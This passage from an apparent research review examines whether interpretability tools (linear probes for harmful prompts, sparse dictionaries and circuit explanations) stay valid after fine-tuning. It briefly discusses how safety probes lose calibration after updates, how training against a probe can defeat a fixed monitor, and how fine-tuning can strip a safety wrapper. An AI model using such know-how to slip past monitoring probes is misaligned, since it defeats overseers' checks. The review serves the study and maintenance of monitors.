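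This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score, benign and harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the order unchanged but puts about 15% of the benign prompts over the threshold. In the first of Shire and Kim's two sets of tests, the rate of false alarms at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second set, it doubled in two and halved in one. The two sets used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so it's unclear which difference explains the gap. False alarms also rose in Tsatsos's distilled models, where the probes at the old threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42%.

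A fixed probe can also fail when training optimises against it, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a new probe can still detect the property afterwards.

### Whether directions turn while firing patterns stay

Stecher and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would rotate the directions of long-lived latents without changing their firing patterns. Nobody has tested this on the latents they meant, but results for probes and dictionaries provide indirect evidence.

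Duan's results fit the prediction best. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUC. The models still distinguished the same examples, but along directions that the old probes could no longer read well. Tsatsos's rotations also support the first half of the prediction, but they weaken its practical conclusion, because the old probes kept working even though directions turned by up to 35°. AUC is also a coarse measure of a firing pattern, because two probes with the same AUC can disagree about many individual prompts.

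Galichin and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the directions stay useful but the firing patterns change. Their overlap measurements fit either account, but the refusal example is harder to explain by rotation alone. If the two sets of latents still differ when both models receive identical prompts, fine-tuning has changed how the model represents harmful requests, at least at the point where it begins to reply.

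The evidence so far suggests that features describing the text, such as whether it contains personal information, mostly remain readable after fine-tuning, sometimes along new directions. Features tied to a behaviour that the fine-tuning is meant to instil, such as refusing, seem more likely to start firing on new inputs. Updating the directions of these features wouldn't be enough to make their old labels correct.

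### Refitting or reusing

Training a new probe takes little work if the labelled examples still exist. In Tsatsos's experiments it required 450 prompts and a simple linear classifier, and the new probe's AUC on XSTest was 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probe's. On OR-Bench, the new probe was better by 0.06 for two of the chat models but worse by 0.03 for another.

Researchers can also repair an old probe without labels by fitting a linear map between the old and new activations, as Dingeto did. Duan repaired all 111 failed cases this way. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC to count as a success, but typical repairs recovered nearly all of it. For personal information, the AUC was originally 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

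The map restores the order of the probe's scores, but the threshold may still be wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, the AUC held up under one common type of map, but the false alarm rate was always more than a factor of 1.5 above or below its target. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of benign prompts brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This step needs no harmful examples or new labels, so there is little reason to skip it after an update. Checking that the probe still catches harmful prompts does require some labelled examples of them.

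Even these checks take a lot of time for an organisation with many probes. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail after an update, using only information available before it. When there was time to test only 30% of the probes, using the model to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler selection methods did. The model only ranks probes by risk, so its predictions don't guarantee that the untested ones still work.

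Dictionaries take far more data to train than probes. Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each of theirs, and the chat dictionary for Mistral-7B took 800 million. But the Mistral researchers also continued training the base dictionary on the chat model's activations, and after 5 million tokens it was of comparable quality and could handle the unusually long activations.

The updated latents were not checked against their old meanings. As with SAE-Track, a latent may have moved to a different feature, so the labels need checking even though updating the dictionary took little compute. A researcher can run the same text through the base model with the old dictionary and the chat model with the updated one, then compare when each latent fires. This requires no labelled data, and only the latents whose firing patterns have changed need new labels.

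## Circuit explanations after further training

After a model is updated, a researcher can refit a probe with a few hundred labelled examples. A circuit explanation is harder to repair, because it describes how several parts of the model work together, and checking it requires intervening on the new model. The clearest example of a circuit explanation that went out of date comes from a network small enough to analyze in detail.

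### Two ways to name a character

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The data were handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings and a fixed label per class. Each training sequence contained two drawings, each followed by its label, and then a third drawing, the query, whose label the network had to give. One of the two labelled drawings always came from the same class as the query.

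The network can answer in two ways. It can find the drawing that resembles the query and copy the label after it, which is a form of in-context learning (ICL). Or it can memorise which label goes with which class. Both methods give the same answer on training sequences, so Singh and colleagues built test sequences on which they give different answers. Suppose character X had label 7 throughout training and character Y had label 12. In the test sequence the labels are swapped, so that X comes with 12 and Y with 7, and the query is X. A network that uses ICL answers 12, and one that relies on memory answers 7.

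Early in training, the network mostly answered from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could answer from either the context or memory, and it gradually relied more on memory until it did so almost every time. By then it had also lost the ability to use arbitrary new labels given in the context.

The memory strategy is a hybrid in which the network learns which label belongs to the query but needs a copy of that label in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). When the right label appeared nowhere in the sequence, the network gave it only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times as long (chance is 0.008%). When the right label appeared next to the wrong drawing, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time.

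### The same second layer, a different first layer

In this network both strategies use both layers, although a network with only one layer can learn CIWL just as well. In ICL, first-layer heads at each label's position attend to the previous position, which holds the drawing, and copy information about it. Second-layer heads, called induction heads, then attend from the query to the label whose drawing best matches it, and copy that label to the output.

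In CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into something like a typical drawing of its class, but could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads can then work as before, matching the query to a label position and copying the label.

Two weight-swapping tests support this account. In the first, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer and output matrix of every checkpoint with those from the end of training. After a short initial period, the combined networks behaved like the original checkpoints, using ICL at first and CIWL later. In the second, they froze the embedding and first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later checkpoints. The behaviour stayed as it was at the frozen checkpoint. The change of strategy must therefore have happened in the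 first half of the network.

After this change, the description "attends to the previous token" is no longer true of the first-layer heads, but "copies the label that matches the query" is still true of the second-layer heads. On ordinary training sequences, the second-layer heads attend to the same position as before, because both strategies select it. Their attention moves to the other label only on sequences with swapped labels. A researcher who checked these induction heads on ordinary data would find their descriptions accurate, even though the network no longer uses the algorithm they were originally part of.

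### Rivals that help each other

ICL appears even though CIWL eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the second layer, which ICL and CIWL share. They trained a network on sequences whose labels were randomly reassigned each time, so that only ICL could solve them, and it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer and output matrix from the end of the standard run, it learned ICL quickly.

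Those weights might have helped because they had been through an ICL phase, so Singh and colleagues also trained a network on sequences that only CIWL could solve and reused its second layer. These weights helped ICL if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier weights were not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised. ICL also failed to appear when the researchers switched a network with fully formed CIWL to the standard data, so ICL depends on CIWL being partly but not fully learned.

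The paper calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and reproduces it in a model with four vectors:

$$\mathcal L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer in its ICL role, and $d$ for the first layer in its CIWL role.

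The loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so one good strategy is enough to make it small. But the constant $\mu$ keeps the ICL error above zero. When $b$ and $c$ are correct, the loss is $\mu$ times the CIWL error if $a$ is correct and $d$ is zero, but it is zero if $d$ is correct and $a$ is zero. The last term adds a penalty when $a$ and $d$ are both nonzero.

In the simulations, $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn. Gradient descent first learns $a$ together with $b$ and $c$. Once $b$ and $c are learned, $d$ catches up, and the penalty pushes $a$ back to zero. The data favour the winner here, unlike in the competition among circles in modular addition.

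Singh and colleagues built competition and sharing into the loss, so the rise and fall of ICL in the simulation is weak evidence by itself. Better support comes from the model's prediction that the faster strategy should win and stay if $\mu$ is zero. In the real task, ICL has a disadvantage because the matching drawing in the context differs from the query, while the label that CIWL matches never varies. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, ICL persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

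The small network's behaviour depends on its design. With two layers, in-context learning (ICL) appeared only when the network learned its own representation of position. In a version with MLPs and 5 drawings per class, ICL faded and later came back, so a strategy that looks final at one checkpoint may still change with further training.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Nobody has found such a complete change of strategy in the standard circuits of language models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

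They studied the algorithm itself on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). After a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom handed the menu to", the model should answer "Anna". In the circuit at the end of training, early heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

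Individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another task requires the model to give a year later than the one in the prompt. On that task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

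Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had survived by measuring each of its three steps separately. For each step, they ablated the heads that should carry it out, then divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. The ratios stayed steady while individual heads changed roles.

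This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm persisted, but a ratio of 50% leaves room for much other computation. The researchers also identified the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing what the heads did, so their result supports the claim that some heads move names but is not evidence that head 6 of layer 4 does. The plural circuit in Pythia-1b had the same weakness, since its most important head at the end was not among the top five at step 2,000.

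Knowing what a head does may not be enough to tell whether it helps or hurts performance on a task. An earlier study of GPT-2 found that copy-suppression heads hurt IOI performance by lowering the score of the correct name. In Pythia, these heads help because they mostly lower the score of the wrong name.

Biderman and colleagues conclude from this work that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across training. They regard a claim that one numbered neuron detects indirect objects as a description of an implementation detail. That is reasonable for a theory of how models learn, but less helpful to someone working on a particular model, who needs to know which head to monitor or edit.

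### Fine-tuning on top of old circuits

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether the attention heads that perform a task in a model still perform it after fine-tuning. The prompt said which object was in each of seven boxes, then named one box, and the model had to give the object inside it. The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, ablating every other head and leaving the MLPs intact.

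| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01, so the old heads still matter. Prakash and colleagues also found that the groups of heads kept their roles. In all the models, these groups track the position of the correct box in the text and use it to retrieve the object. Copying activations from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B improved its answers, which would be unlikely if the models represented the information in incompatible ways.

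Strengthening what was already there, which the paper's title suggests was the main effect of fine-tuning, explains only part of the arithmetic models' improvement. They gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B, but the original 72 heads alone gained only 7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat, so more than half of the improvement depended on other heads. When the researchers searched for a circuit from scratch in each of these two models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72, so the old explanation was still largely correct but had become incomplete.

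In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) reach a similar conclusion about abilities that seem to disappear. In their controlled experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capability. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, and the hidden capability returned after a few steps of further training on a task that needed it. In such a case, a circuit explanation could remain true even though the capability no longer showed in the model's answers. The result also implies that developers can accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training the model for something unrelated.

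### How far circuits move

A 2026 study gives a much less stable picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps* (a different group from the one that studied superposition and power laws), fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on a series of tasks and extracted circuits throughout. Their main measure, circuit distance, adds up the changes in every connection's effect:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i,j} \big| I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'} \big| .$$

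Here $I_{ij}^{\theta}$ is how much the output of a model with weights $\theta$ changes when the researchers intervene on the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. The components are individual weight matrices in the attention heads and MLPs. The researchers also rescale the distance so that tasks with larger outputs don't automatically score higher.

Circuit distance can be large even when a circuit keeps all its parts. If two connections have effects of 3 and 1 before fine-tuning and 2 and 2 afterwards, the distance is 2, half the total effect. The test that Prakash and colleagues used would still show the same heads performing the same function.

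Attention components usually moved more than MLP components. On a task that requires repeating a pattern from the prompt, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs (in units of $10^{-5}$). On a set of factual statements, the distances were 1.15 and 0.46. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between skills, which depend more on attention, and knowledge, which is stored mainly in MLPs. But on a pronoun task, MLPs moved slightly more than attention (0.95 and 0.89).

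Circuits changed even on tasks the model had already mastered. The researchers selected examples from three datasets that the model answered correctly every time, and fine-tuned it on those. The attention distances were 0.80 to 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks where it initially did poorly. However, the model was also training on a second task, and its accuracy on the mastered examples fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The results therefore don't show that a circuit will change while the model continues to perform a task equally well.

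### Locating components before updating them

Some methods locate the components responsible for a behaviour and then train only those, freezing the rest. Developers use these methods to edit facts or remove dangerous knowledge with fewer side effects. If the circuit moves during training, the methods may freeze components that become important to the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training only 800 components from the initial circuit. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but hardly better than training 800 random components. They conclude that the initial circuit was out of date. A simpler possibility is that many sets of 800 components are good enough, and that the benefit comes from training fewer components.

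A further experiment favours their explanation. They fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the resulting circuit, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This did substantially better on arithmetic, which suggests that the choice of components matters and that the initial circuit was a poor guide to which ones to train. The method isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

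They also argue that locating components seems to work in published studies because those studies deal mostly with facts, and MLPs move less. Their comparison weakly supports this. When they made a model forget hazardous biology, the located components scored 0.736 on forgetting and random ones scored 0.716. For the pattern-repeating task, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

### Circuits that vary in an unchanged model

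As with dictionaries, any comparison between circuits needs a baseline from a model that hasn't changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that this baseline overlap can be low. They repeated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, resampling the same examples with replacement each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

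The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72, even though the model was the same. With newly generated or paraphrased examples, the overlap was about 0.8, or 89 shared connections. The choice of method could have a much larger effect. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the same family of methods gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.09.

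Part of the variation is real, because when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual approximation, it still varied between inputs by about half its average size. The approximation added more noise. They suggest treating a circuit as stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8, and mention that a circuit might have a stable core even when its minor connections change.

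Measurement error weakens the evidence from circuit distance in particular. Chen and colleagues measured how well circuits from two random fifths of the data agreed at the same checkpoint. On arithmetic, the rank correlation was only 0.45 for attention and 0.66 for MLPs. Attention was also less consistent than MLPs on the pattern-repeating and factual tasks, so some of the extra movement measured in attention may be error. Chen and colleagues don't report the distance between two circuits extracted separately from the same weights, which would show how much of the movement is error.

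The studies that found stability are less affected by this problem. Prakash and colleagues tested a fixed set of heads, so they didn't need to estimate a new circuit for the fine-tuned models. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 examples for IOI, which makes the exact membership of their circuits uncertain, but they also tested what each head did. Noise in circuit discovery would tend to make circuits look less stable than they are, yet Tigges and colleagues still found a stable algorithm.

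### New concepts that compete for connections

Two studies from January 2026 look at larger changes in training. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the plural circuit) taught models facts about invented concepts. They created these facts by taking relations from a database of common knowledge and replacing the real names with fictional ones. They then trained the models on unrelated biographies and tracked how the models forgot the facts.

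The circuit extracted for each concept preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. In GPT-2 Large, the circuits became denser while the model learned, then levelled off. During further training on biographies, they became slightly denser again before becoming sparser. Denser circuits were associated with more learning (a correlation of 0.45) and more forgetting (0.46).

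The paper treats this as a trade-off between learning a concept strongly and keeping it, but part of the trade-off follows from how learning and forgetting are defined. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the right answer at the start, after learning and after training on the biographies, learning is $s_1 - s_0$ and forgetting is $s_1 - s_2$. A high $s_1$ raises both, because a concept that the model has learned well can lose more of its score.

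The circuits were still useful for choosing examples for replay. In a test with real facts, replaying the old examples with the densest circuits as 1% of the new training data preserved an accuracy of 22%, compared with 12% for random examples and 2% without replay. Choosing the facts the model recalled most reliably might have worked just as well without any circuits, but the paper doesn't test this.

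The study's best evidence of competition comes from training concepts together. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and 0.76 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 least similar ones. The same pattern held in three other models, and also when the concepts had no words in common. Similar concepts shared more of their circuits, which suggests that they interfered by using the same connections. However, nobody tested this by intervening on the shared connections.

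Like a count of features, a circuit's density doesn't reveal whether the circuit kept its original members.

### Changing how a model generates text

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined a more drastic kind of further training, which turns an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. An ordinary model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides.

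Kong and colleagues compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they took the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. The table shows the approximate number of shared connections, calculated from their overlap scores, and the average layer of the important components before and after conversion.

| Task | Shared connections, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Shared connections, LLaMA pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
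|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in missing text | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The first two tasks depend only on earlier text, while the other two require the model to satisfy constraints across the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old circuits unless they no longer suit the task, in which case it reorganises them. The shift between layers supports this well, since the important computation moved to much earlier layers in both models on the last two tasks. The evidence from shared connections is less clear, because the Qwen pair kept more of them on filling in text than on IOI.

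Removing the shared IOI connections from the converted Qwen model's circuit cut its accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92%. The comparison between the models covers only problems both could solve, about a fifth of those in the arithmetic task. Conversion also changed both the training data and the objective, so it's unclear which caused the reorganisation.

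### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results concern different claims, so they can all be true. A model can keep the outline of an algorithm, as Tigges and colleagues found, while training moves its steps to other heads and changes the strength of nearly every connection. These changes would all count toward circuit distance but would barely affect the test of the algorithm.

Prakash et al. and Chen et al. disagree less than their titles suggest. The original 72 heads explained most of what the arithmetic models could do, but the models had also come to use about a hundred new ones. Training only the original heads would have prevented that change. An old circuit can therefore explain an updated model well and still be a poor guide to which components to train next.

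It is harder to say whether language models ever replace an algorithm as completely as the network of Singh and colleagues did. A test of which heads matter could easily miss such a change, because the same second-layer heads served both strategies in that network. Tests of what each head does, like those of Tigges and colleagues, would probably detect it. But the best evidence for a stable algorithm comes from IOI and the box task, where the names and the contents of the boxes are arbitrary, so recalling memorised answers from the weights was never a serious alternative.

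Factual questions would be a better test case. A model can name the capital of a country by copying it from the prompt or by recalling it, and a prompt that gives the wrong capital shows which it is doing, much as the swapped labels did. Running this test and the weight swaps at successive checkpoints would show whether the model had changed its strategy and which layers were responsible.
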